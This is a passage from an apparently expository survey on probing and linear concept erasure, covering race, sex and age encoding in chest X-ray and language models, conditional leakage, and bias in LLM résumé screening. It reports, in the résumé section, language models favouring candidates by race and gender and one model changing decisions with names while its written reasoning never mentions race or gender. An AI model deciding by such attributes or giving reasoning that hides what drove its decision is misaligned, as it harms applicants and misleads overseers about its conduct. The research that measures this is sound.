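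Cross-validation may explain why BiomedCLIP's score of 0.442 for age is below chance. If the means of two groups are exactly equal over the whole dataset, any difference d between them in the four fifths used for training must be offset by a difference of about −4d in the remaining fifth. The probe learns the difference in the training data, which is reversed in the test data.

Studies using other data and methods also found that attributes could still be predicted after linear erasure. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used linear regression to subtract an attribute from the vectors, but an MLP could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) tested whether eye images still revealed that patients were 60 or older after erasure, and reports that linear probes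 scored 0.44 to 0.49 while an MLP scored 0.60 to 0.80.

Matching more than the means does not necessarily solve the problem. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) describes exploratory experiments on detecting edema, or fluid in the lungs, in CheXpert images. An ordinary model had a demographic probe score of 0.961. The score was still between 0.650 and 0.853 after a method that matches the groups' moments as if their vectors were normally distributed, and between 0.834 and 0.876 after LEOPARD, the density-matching projection. Each setting had only one training run, so the results are a reason for caution about the methods but not enough to rank them.

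### Whether a disease model uses what a probe can read

A common way to test a disease model is to train a linear probe for race on its last set of vectors. Gichoya and colleagues had used it to argue that disease models probably pick up cues to race and use them in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, ran the same test on four networks, two of which had never learned anything from an X-ray. On CheXpert, the AUROCs for recognising each group were:

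| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for disease on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained for disease on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs scored almost the same as the disease models. It cannot have learned a link between race and lung disease, so the disease models' scores are not evidence that they learned one. Even random weights preserve a good deal of information about race.

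Glocker and colleagues describe how a network can contain information about an attribute without using it. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, the disease score is x₁ + x₂, and x₁ − x₂ determines the patient's sex. If the sum and the difference are independent, the disease score contains no information about sex. A probe can still recover sex perfectly by weighting the same coordinates differently. The probe would give the same result if the disease score were x₁ − x₂, but the model would then be using sex, or something inseparable from it, for every diagnosis.

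They call a positive probe result necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model uses an attribute. By the equal-means theorem, it is necessary, given enough data, if the final layer is linear and gives men and women different average scores. It is not necessary if the scores differ only in their spread or if the final layers are nonlinear.

Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. It predicted disease about as well as the disease-only model, but its average AUROC was about 0.17 higher for race and 0.07 higher for sex than that of probes on the disease-only model. Race is therefore much less linearly accessible in a model trained only for disease than it could be. In the joint network, disease, sex and race varied mostly along different directions, which suggests that the disease output made little use of sex or race. The researchers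 found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but they warn that their plots could miss weak links.

Kim and colleagues measured more directly how much classifiers use an attribute, on 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images from 60,518 patients. For each of 24 attributes, they subtracted the part of the embedding that the attribute predicts linearly, trained a new classifier for a finding such as pneumonia, and recorded how far its AUROC fell. They did this for ten findings and six models. For continuous attributes such as age, they measured encoding by R², the share of the attribute's variance that a linear probe explains.

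| Attribute | How well a linear probe reads it | Average fall in diagnostic AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUROC 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | AUROC 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | AUROC 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Age | R² 0.555 | 0.012 |

Removing the attribute that was easiest to read had almost no effect on how well findings could be predicted. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly an attribute and a finding occur together in the patients, was a better guide to how much prediction would worsen. The absolute value of its logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in these drops. For example, heart failure often accompanies fluid in the lungs, so vectors that encode one help to predict the other.

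A small fall in AUROC does not prove that the original classifier ignored the attribute, because the new classifier could have replaced it with correlated features, as the refitted profession classifier did with the biographies. A harmful use of race can also leave AUROC almost unchanged. If a classifier added the same amount to every Black patient's score, the ranking within each racial group would not change, and the overall AUROC might change little. Kim and colleagues describe their measure as an association with linear use, not a causal effect.

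Kim and colleagues also found that removing race barely changed the gap in AUROC between the best and worst of four racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. The model's use of race may not have caused the gap, or much of the gap may have been noise, which no form of erasure could reduce. Because a gap between the best and worst group is never negative, chance variation makes it greater than zero even when every group is equally easy to diagnose. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) estimated that chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.046 in the same hospital's data, where the median gap was 0.060.

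Comparisons of different layers also show no simple link between encoding and unequal performance. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, built classifiers from different layers of RAD-DINO. The early layers encoded race least strongly, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for late layers. But classifiers built from the early layers had the largest differences in diagnostic performance between groups.

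### Errors at a shared threshold

A hospital using a classifier must choose a threshold above which it treats an image as positive. At that threshold, two groups can have different error rates even if the classifier ranks the patients in each group equally well.

Suppose healthy patients in group A have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0, ill patients have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. In group B every score is 0.5 higher. The AUROC within each group is 0.92. With a threshold of 1 for everyone, the classifier wrongly flags 16% of healthy patients in group A and 31% in group B, and it detects 84% of ill patients in group A and 93% in group B. Raising the threshold to 1.5 for group B would give both groups the same rates without any change to the model.

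Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern in chest X-ray classifiers. They trained logistic regressions for 13 findings on the frozen vectors of nine public models, which gave 117 classifiers, and tested them separately at the two hospitals that had recorded race. No classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups at either hospital. But the share of healthy images wrongly flagged differed significantly between groups in 107 classifiers at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. The median difference between the highest and lowest group was 12 percentage points in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

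The group with the fewest false alarms often also had the most missed findings. Among patients under 40 in Boston, the classifiers had a median false alarm rate of 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and detected 50% of their findings. For white patients, the figures were 28% and 70%.

The classifiers may have ranked some groups better than others even where AUROC did not differ significantly. In Boston, a typical classifier's AUROC would have had to differ by at least 0.082 between groups to reach significance, even before correction for multiple tests. Age is also an exception, since 64 of the 117 classifiers ranked some age groups significantly better than others within hospitals.

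The difference in false alarms remained after training on racially balanced images, and it also appeared in a network with random weights. A model therefore does not need to learn to represent race for the difference to appear. The difference could still depend on information about race in the vectors, since random networks preserve some of this information. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers check each group's threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test this remedy.

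This distinction helps reconcile two results about erasure. Kim and colleagues removed age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation together and saw no systematic change in the AUROC gaps between sexes or age groups. Askari and Golnari found a large change in underdiagnosis, an error rate measured at a threshold. It is the share of images with disease that the model classes as having no finding. Before erasure, BiomedCLIP's underdiagnosis rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. LEACE reduced this gap to 5.4 points. On RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Overall AUROC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

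A likely explanation is that young patients are healthy more often, so a model that can use age information is more likely to predict "no finding" for any young patient, including those who are ill. LEACE removes this bias from every linear classifier by making its average output the same for each age group. The classifiers here were MLPs, which this guarantee does not cover, but they may still have relied mainly on linearly accessible age information.

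The result has several weaknesses as evidence about age. LEACE had erased sex and race at the same time, and Askari and Golnari report no comparison with deleting random directions. The 95% interval for the fall on BiomedCLIP is 7.3 to 15.3 points, but it comes from only three training runs. Patients aged 80 or over went from 2.7 points below the reference group to 3.5 above it, so erasure moved some errors to older patients. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but this change is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

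### Whether to remove the attributes

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that making a medical model's vectors independent of patients' demographic attributes is neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to be fair.

Their first objection is that if the vectors are independent of sex, the model must give the same share of positive results to men and women, even when a disease is more common in one group. This would be absurd for breast cancer, and for any disease the error rates of the two groups would add up to at least the difference in how common it is, by the same argument that limited accuracy for the nurses and engineers to 70%. When a disease is more common in one group, even a perfect classifier would fail the test of independence, because its correct diagnoses would carry information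 about the group.

Removal can even create a difference in treatment where there was none. In the earlier example without the shift, ill patients average 2 and healthy ones average 0 in both groups. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other are ill, the group averages are 0.6 and 0.2. Removal moves both to 0.4, so the average score no longer differs between groups. At a threshold of 1, the model detected 84% of ill patients in each group before removal. Afterwards, it detects 79% in the group with more disease and 88% in the other.

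A weaker condition avoids this problem by requiring independence only among patients with the same diagnosis. Petersen and colleagues object that one diagnosis can cover very different cases. If ill patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease, matching the groups means giving the same vector to patients whose illnesses differ in severity. The model then treats similar patients differently according to their group, inside the network, where an audit of the final layer would not find it. Independence also depends on both the model and the dataset, so it may not hold at another hospital.

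They also question the word "encodes", since a vector that records only signs of disease can correlate with sex, as the vector that recorded only profession did. Some encoding may also be useful. A model that learns its own continuous measure of a trait such as body size could work better for patients who do not fit the categories on a form than a model that receives those categories.

A different approach requires a model's prediction to stay the same if only the patient's sex were different. This is closer to what people usually mean by equal treatment, but Petersen and colleagues point out that nobody has clearly defined what the changed image would be. Sex affects torso shape, tissue, organ size and how some diseases appear, and someone would have to decide which of these to alter.

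One argument for removing demographic information from an embedding is that a model cannot misuse information it does not have. Developers may use the same embedding for many classifiers, and may train them on records in which race and diagnosis are misleadingly correlated. Petersen and colleagues accept that models that encode demographic attributes can discriminate. They object to requiring strict independence from these attributes, but allow that penalizing *unnecessarily* strong encoding may help. They also accept that equal rates of positive results across groups can be a reasonable goal when a model is used to distribute scarce resources.

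Linear erasure provides only part of this protection. An MLP trained on the erased RAD-DINO vectors could use sex almost as well as before. Erasure also did not help hide which patients' images were in the training data. For MLP classifiers on RAD-DINO, an attack that tries to identify these patients had an AUROC of 0.907 before LEACE and 0.913 after.

Sutariya and Petersen instead tried to remove cues to race from the image by cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs. They trained disease models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert. Cropping lowered the AUROC of a race probe from 0.623 to 0.593 and the average diagnostic difference between racial groups from 0.078 to 0.068. Diagnostic AUROC hardly changed, at 0.738 compared with 0.742. But on new patients from MIMIC-CXR, the race probe did no worse after cropping, and the diagnostic difference was slightly larger. Because the probe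 was linear, its lower score on CheXpert does not show how much information about race a nonlinear classifier could still recover.

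## Attributes hidden overall but readable within diagnosis groups

Most of the probes so far looked for an attribute across a whole population. As with the Othello discs, a linear probe can perform at chance across the population and still read the attribute within subgroups, such as people who share a diagnosis. He et al. prove that this must happen after linear erasure if the attribute is associated with the task and a linear classifier can still perform the task.

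The main example is a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train classifiers for pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air around the lung. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, and the hospital wants to hide which patients have one because a tube reveals past treatment. Having a chest tube is not a protected attribute, but the same mathematics applies to sex or race.

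### What the diagnosis alone reveals

Let W be 1 if a patient has a pneumothorax, and let Z be 1 if the patient has a chest tube. W is now the task label, not the whitening matrix from the LEACE formula. Guessing Z from the diagnosis alone, which He and colleagues call *imputation*, can already be fairly accurate. *Conditional leakage* is the additional information about Z that the vector R provides. It exists when R and Z are dependent among patients with the same W.

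Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a pneumothorax, π₀ the same share among patients without a tube, and β = π₁ − π₀. Now use the diagnosis as a score for the tube. In a random pair of one patient with a tube and one without, the patient with the tube has the higher score with probability π₁(1 − π₀) and the lower score with probability π₀(1 − π₁). Ties count as one half, so

AUROC = 0.5 + [π₁(1 − π₀) − π₀(1 − π₁)] / 2 = 0.5 + β/2

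If β is negative, reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.5 + |β|/2. He et al. prove that without conditional leakage, no classifier can exceed this label-only ceiling, even if it receives both R and W. An AUROC above the ceiling is therefore evidence of conditional leakage, but leakage may still be present when the AUROC is below it.

Some auditors treat a result below the label-only level as reassuring. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to send compressed photographs of faces so that smiling could be recognised but sex could not. Guessing sex from the smile label alone is right 58.0% of the time, and an MLP trained on the vectors was right 54.8% of the time. They concluded that the vectors reveal no more about sex than the task prediction does. However, a second classifier, given only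 the network's smile predictions, was right 57.4% of the time. The network computes those predictions from the same vectors, so the MLP was evidently not the best possible classifier.

### A coordinate with equal means

Suppose half of the people have Z = 1. W is 1 for 80% of them and for 20% of the others, so the label-only ceiling is 0.8. The released vector has one coordinate, W − 0.6Z:

| W | Z | Share of people | W − 0.6Z |
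|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 |

The coordinate averages 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 when Z = 1 and also 0.2 when Z = 0, so by the equal-means theorem, a fully trained logistic regression gives everyone the same score. Ranking people directly by the coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.64, well below the ceiling. But among people with W = 1, the coordinate is 0.4 if Z = 1 and 1 if Z = 0. Among people with W = 0, it is −0.6 if Z = 1 and 0 if Z = 0. A linear probe that also receives W always predicts Z correctly, because W minus the coordinate is 0.6Z.

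LEACE can produce this coordinate. If the original vector is (W, Z), it turns the first coordinate into W − 0.6Z plus a constant and makes the second the same for everyone.

A nonlinear probe could predict Z here without being given W, because the four values are all different. But if W and Z are independent coin tosses and the released number records only whether they differ, no classifier can predict Z from that number alone better than chance, even though anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly.

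### Why overall and within-group guardedness conflict

The proof needs only the averages. Suppose that no linear probe can read Z among people with the same value of W. The equal-means theorem then applies within each diagnosis. Everyone with W = 1 has the same average vector m₁ whether Z is 0 or 1, and everyone with W = 0 has the average m₀. A group in which a share π has W = 1 therefore has the overall average m₀ + π(m₁ − m₀), and the averages of the two Z groups differ by

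β(m₁ − m₀)

Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, m₁ must equal m₀, so a linear probe cannot read the diagnosis either. When W and Z are associated, a representation can therefore have at most two of three properties: overall guardedness, guardedness within each diagnosis, and a linear signal for the task.

The conflict remains under stronger erasure. The same argument works for the average of any bounded function of R, so it also applies to methods such as Obliviator, which are designed to make R fully independent of Z. If vectors are independent of Z but still carry information about W, they must carry information about Z among people with the same W.

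Conditional leakage can also survive LEACE when W and Z are unrelated. The difference in representation between patients with and without a tube may point in one direction among those with a pneumothorax and in another among the rest. LEACE removes only a single direction, so in that case it cannot remove both differences.

Overall guardedness also makes the task harder for linear classifiers. In the example, subtracting 0.6Z reduces the distance between people with W = Z = 1 and people with W = Z = 0 from 1 to 0.4. Pairs with one person from each of these groups make up 64% of the pairs that a task classifier has to rank. If the first coordinate also has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, ranking people by it orders 92% of all pairs correctly before the subtraction and 79% afterwards.

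### Chest tubes and celebrity faces

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, on which experts had marked each pneumothorax and chest tube. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. β is therefore 0.77, and the label-only ceiling is 0.886. They fitted LEACE on some patients' vectors to erase tube status, then trained logistic regressions and MLPs to recover it from the vectors of other patients.

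For the conditional score, the attacker also receives the diagnosis, and the AUROC compares only patients with the same diagnosis. These are the results for RAD-DINO, with a column for the task-conditional eraser that He and colleagues propose:

| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnoses, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
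| Tube, within diagnoses, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the vectors pass two common audits. A linear probe performs at chance on the data used to fit the eraser, as it always does after LEACE, and the best attack on all patients stays below the ceiling. But within diagnosis groups, an attacker reaches 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797).

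Most of this leakage is nonlinear, and the theorem does not predict its size. Some of the logistic regression's 0.606 comes from fitting the eraser on other patients. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the released vectors themselves, logistic regression scored 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among patients with one. The linear leakage the theorem predicts is therefore real but small here. The result for patients without a pneumothorax is less certain, because each test set contained only 34 of them with a tube.

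Erasure reduced task performance in the predicted pattern. Before LEACE, the linear probe separated pneumothoraces with a tube from images showing neither condition with an AUROC of 0.949, and untreated pneumothoraces from the same images with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, these figures fell to 0.614 and 0.808, so treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. The MLP's performance fell little because the MLP could still use nonlinear information about the diagnosis.

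After LEACE, the selected attackers reached 0.671 within diagnoses on DINOv2 vectors and 0.648 on BiomedCLIP vectors. These figures are probably too low, because the selection procedure sometimes picked logistic regression, while MLPs alone reached 0.723 and 0.731, respectively.

He and colleagues varied the strength of the association using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". They tested 85 pairs of labels, one as the task and one as the attribute to hide, with |β| between 0 and 0.684. After LEACE, the within-group AUROC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 across four image models. An MLP tested on all groups together scored almost the same, with an average difference of about 0.003, so an overall audit with an MLP would have found nearly all of this leakage. Testing within task groups therefore adds most when the association is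 strong, as it is for chest tubes.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

Task-conditional LEACE follows the same steps as LEACE but removes different directions. It finds these one or two directions by comparing people with and without the attribute separately within each value of W. Fitting it requires labels for both the attribute and W for each person, but the fitted formula can be applied to new vectors without labels.

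In the example, the method leaves W unchanged in the vector (W, Z) and replaces Z with 0.2 + 0.6W, the best estimate of Z from W. The new vector contains no information beyond W, but W still predicts Z with an AUROC of 0.8 because the method is designed to give up overall guardedness.

On the chest X-rays, this reduced the linear probe's loss on pneumothorax from 0.176 to 0.042. Part of the gain could come from letting the probe use tubes as a shortcut, but the method also did better than LEACE on images without tubes (0.854 against 0.808). It did not stop nonlinear attackers, whose AUROC within diagnosis groups was almost the same as after LEACE. An auditor who looked only at the overall AUROC, 0.857 for the method and 0.804 for LEACE, would wrongly conclude that the method leaks more than LEACE beyond what the diagnosis reveals.

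On CelebA, the method removed about two thirds of the task loss that comes from comparing people with different values of Z, but only for the third of the 85 pairs with the strongest associations. For the third with the weakest associations, it did slightly worse than LEACE. The average improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Whether within-group erasure is appropriate depends on the task label. It is reasonable to hold an accurate diagnosis fixed. But if the label is a past hiring decision, and those decisions favoured men, erasing sex only within each value of the label would leave the bias in place.

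### Keeping the task signal with SPLINCE

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) try to preserve task information while maintaining overall guardedness. Their method, SPLINCE, removes the covariance between the vectors and the attribute but leaves the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. Among the linear methods that do both, it changes the vectors least. They report that it outperforms other methods on the biographies.

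The incompatibility result implies that SPLINCE must leave linear information about Z within at least one task group whenever W and Z are associated. For a two-valued attribute, it also discards the same direction as LEACE. Applied to the vector (W, Z), it produces the coordinates 1.56 × (W − 0.6Z) and 0.94 × (W − 0.6Z), plus constants. Together they amount to LEACE's coordinate on a larger scale. A linear classifier retrained without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after either method, so SPLINCE can help only other classifiers, such as those trained before the erasure.

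Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compared LEACE and SPLINCE on BERT's vectors for the biographies of surgeons and nurses. In this data, gender and profession are about as strongly associated as tubes and pneumothorax (|β| = 0.76). After either method, a linear probe on the whole population had a balanced accuracy below 55% for gender. Separate linear probes for surgeons and nurses reached 97.5% after LEACE and 97.3% after SPLINCE, down from 99.3% before erasure.

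Here the within-group leakage is linear and almost complete, unlike in the X-rays. This may be partly because gender is much easier to read from these biographies than a tube is from an X-ray. Pont and Garth also trained a separate probe for each profession, while He and colleagues' logistic regression had to use the same weights for both diagnoses. New profession classifiers did about equally badly after both methods. Their accuracy on the worst combination of profession and gender fell from 78.8% to 59.5% with LEACE and 59.0% with SPLINCE.

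Some erasure methods create conditional leakage. One method for medical embeddings subtracts the average difference between the groups from every vector with Z = 1. If a vector contains only W, it gives no information about Z among patients with the same diagnosis, but subtracting 0.6 whenever Z = 1 turns it into W − 0.6Z, which differs with Z among those patients. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that this method raised an MLP's within-diagnosis AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP.

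### What an auditor should report

He and colleagues recommend reporting the label-only ceiling, the conditional AUROC of nonlinear attackers and the AUROC within each task group. The within-group figures matter because an average can hide a group in which the attribute is easy to read. Reports should also give the number of people with and without the attribute in each group, since the rarest combination of group and attribute often limits what the audit can detect.

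An auditor can also measure conditional leakage in bits with a method that Hewitt and colleagues call conditional probing. It trains one probe on W alone and another on W and R together, then subtracts the first probe's performance from the second's. With log-loss, the difference estimates conditional V-information:

I_V(R→Z | W) = H_V(Z|W) − H_V(Z|W, R)

In the example, a linear probe recovers 0.28 bits about Z from W alone, nothing from the vector R = W − 0.6Z alone, and the full 1 bit from both together. Conditional probing therefore finds that R adds 0.72 bits to what W provides. Subtracting W's separate score from R's would give −0.28 bits, which wrongly suggests that R adds nothing.

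A linear probe on W and R together can still miss leakage like that of the two coin tosses. Separate probes for each value of W avoid this, but each has less training data.

Garg recommends reporting every probe score with a floor, the score that simple inputs achieve on their own, and choosing those inputs before seeing the results. The label-only ceiling is one such floor. Garg then measures how much of the distance from the floor to the best possible score the probe covers. For the tube, this measure would be negative for the overall attack after LEACE, because the attack's score of 0.804 is below the floor of 0.886. Garg also describes a variant that gives the probe both the diagnosis and the vector, to measure what the vector adds.

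## Whether a model acts on the race or sex it encodes: résumé screening and face classifiers

An auditor who can read applicants' sex from a hiring model's vectors still does not know whether the model's decisions depend on it. The auditor can test this by changing the input, for instance by putting a woman's name on a man's résumé, and seeing whether the decision changes. Another test is to remove or alter the information about sex in the representation and run the rest of the network on the edited vector.

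Changing the input can reveal any use of the attribute, whether or not the network stores it linearly, and the auditor needs no access to the vectors. But a name can also suggest age or social class, and the test covers only the cues the auditor thinks of changing. Editing the representation can cover many cues at once and show where in the network the attribute matters, but the edit may remove correlated information or leave part of the attribute behind.

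### Encoded properties that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using data in which a particular property could not help with the answer. In one version, the property was tense, and they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They then froze the networks and trained an MLP probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

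The probe was 82.8% accurate on one recurrent network, where chance was 50%, and 82.9% accurate on the same kind of network trained on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In an experiment on the full set of pairs, replacing these with random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. A network can therefore retain information from earlier training that its task doesn't require.

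Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property from BERT's vectors. They applied INLP to the last layer until a linear classifier could no longer predict the property, then passed the edited vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any edit was about 94%. These are some of the results, in percent:

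| Property | Linear probe | Guessing the largest class | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

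Removing part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. A linear probe could also find the start of a phrase quite well, but removing that information didn't lower word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removal hurt word prediction. The last row shows a limit of the random-direction control, since deleting almost any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors ruins word prediction.

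Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. More generally, a result where removal changes nothing needs careful interpretation, because removal can have little effect even when the correct answer depends on the removed feature. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, used sentence pairs whose correct answer depends on exactly two known features. Removing either feature from the vectors of one RoBERTa model changed its accuracy of 79.8% by less than 0.1 points. When they removed the correct answer itself from the vectors, the accuracy of linear probes for the answer fell from 78.1% to 40.6%, but the model's own accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

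Rozanova and colleagues think that INLP removed too few of the many dimensions to matter. Another likely reason is that RoBERTa's final classifier has a hidden layer and can use nonlinear information that INLP leaves in place. A linear final layer could hardly reach 78% accuracy on vectors from which linear probes reach 41%. So if a hiring model's decisions stay the same after sex is linearly removed, the model may not use sex, or it may use nonlinear information about it.

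### Résumé screening in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025) used both kinds of test on language models that screen job applicants in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They varied the names on 111 real résumés from people in information technology to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

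With simple prompts, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about two percentage points in the four open models (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and 27B, and Mistral Small 24B). Adding realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 points. In Mistral, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they gave yes-or-no answers to prompts containing details about Meta. All the gaps that emerged favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

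The models' written reasoning did not reveal the influence of the names. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

The researchers could edit the vectors only in the open models. Their method, affine concept editing, works as follows:

1. Run the model on short synthetic texts about people of different races and genders, and average the vectors for each group at every layer.
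2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and rescale the result to length 1. Call this direction u.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average values of v·u.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace each vector v, at every layer and token, with v − (v·u − b)u.

The last step sets every vector's component along u to the same value, b. The method does this for one race direction and one gender direction. Afterwards, the gaps were typically below one percentage point and always below 2.5.

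The edit also worked when a college affiliation, rather than a name, signalled race. When résumés had no names, the models favoured those that mentioned an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those that mentioned Georgetown or Emory. Editing with race directions learned from the synthetic texts greatly reduced this gap. Karvonen and Marks regard this as their best evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to a college's prestige or location.

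### What the success of a linear edit establishes

The résumés and prompts were the same before and after the edit, so the smaller gaps are good evidence that the models' decisions depended on information along these directions. The models still worked after the edit. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points (Mistral) to 3.7 points (Gemma-3 12B).

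The edit can shrink the gaps and still leave race linearly detectable. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, whose standard deviations are 1 and 2. Step 2 then gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.5). Setting everyone's value along it to a constant still leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.4) between the averages, so by the equal-means theorem, a linear probe with enough data could still detect the group. The directions also came from synthetic texts, so they may not exactly match the differences between real résumés.

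The size of the remaining gaps suggests that nonlinear information about race had little effect on average interview rates in these tests. It could still have affected individual decisions. If 5% of candidates get an interview only with a Black-sounding name and another 5% only with a white-sounding name, the average gap is zero even though changing the name would change the decision for 10% of candidates. A model that favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs can also show no overall gap. The effect of sex in such a model depends on occupation, and a single direction for sex may miss this kind of nonlinear use. Counting the decisions that change with the name, separately for each occupation, would reveal both patterns.

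The direction of the bias depends on the models and the setting. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports gender gaps of 3 to 5 points in five of seven models, all favouring women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six open models gave women lower recommendation scores when a job posting used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness. It also reports that coded exclusionary language in postings lowered the scores of non-white candidates.

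### Ethnicity and gender in anonymised résumés

Employers often delete names from résumés to prevent discrimination. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether this is enough in Singapore. They wrote 100 neutral résumés and made 40 versions of each, keeping the qualifications the same but adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women.

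When asked to guess ethnicity and gender from these details, 18 language models achieved F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. F1 accounts for both false positives and false negatives, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Languages alone were almost enough to identify ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score was 0.972 with all the details and 0.130 after the researchers had removed them all, taking out languages last. Hobbies and activities mainly revealed gender.

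The models also compared each version with the neutral résumé, in both orders, and scored all the versions separately. Overall, they favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for a short explanation did not reliably reduce the differences and sometimes increased them.

A model that can name an applicant's ethnicity when asked does not necessarily infer it while screening résumés. Similarly, a model could rank an applicant who lists a robotics club above one who lists baking without representing gender, just as a probe can succeed by reading a correlate of the attribute it is meant to detect. The effect on applicants is the same either way, but a developer who wants to correct it needs to know the cause. Editing the gender direction, as in the college test, would help show whether the model is using gender or only the activities that correlate with it.

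### Connecting internal features to decisions

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, measured both decisions and vectors. They had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

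Inside one such model, Olmo-3-32B, they changed one label at a time and measured how far the last token's vector moved towards the answer that selects the candidate. They then compared this with the movement in the same model before instruction training. At the final layer, training had changed the movement by +0.440 for Black candidates, +0.267 for women and −0.083 for disabled candidates, the same pattern as in the decisions. This agreement is expected because the model computes its answer almost directly from the final layer. The differences first appeared in deeper layers, which better indicates where the model turns the labels into a preference.

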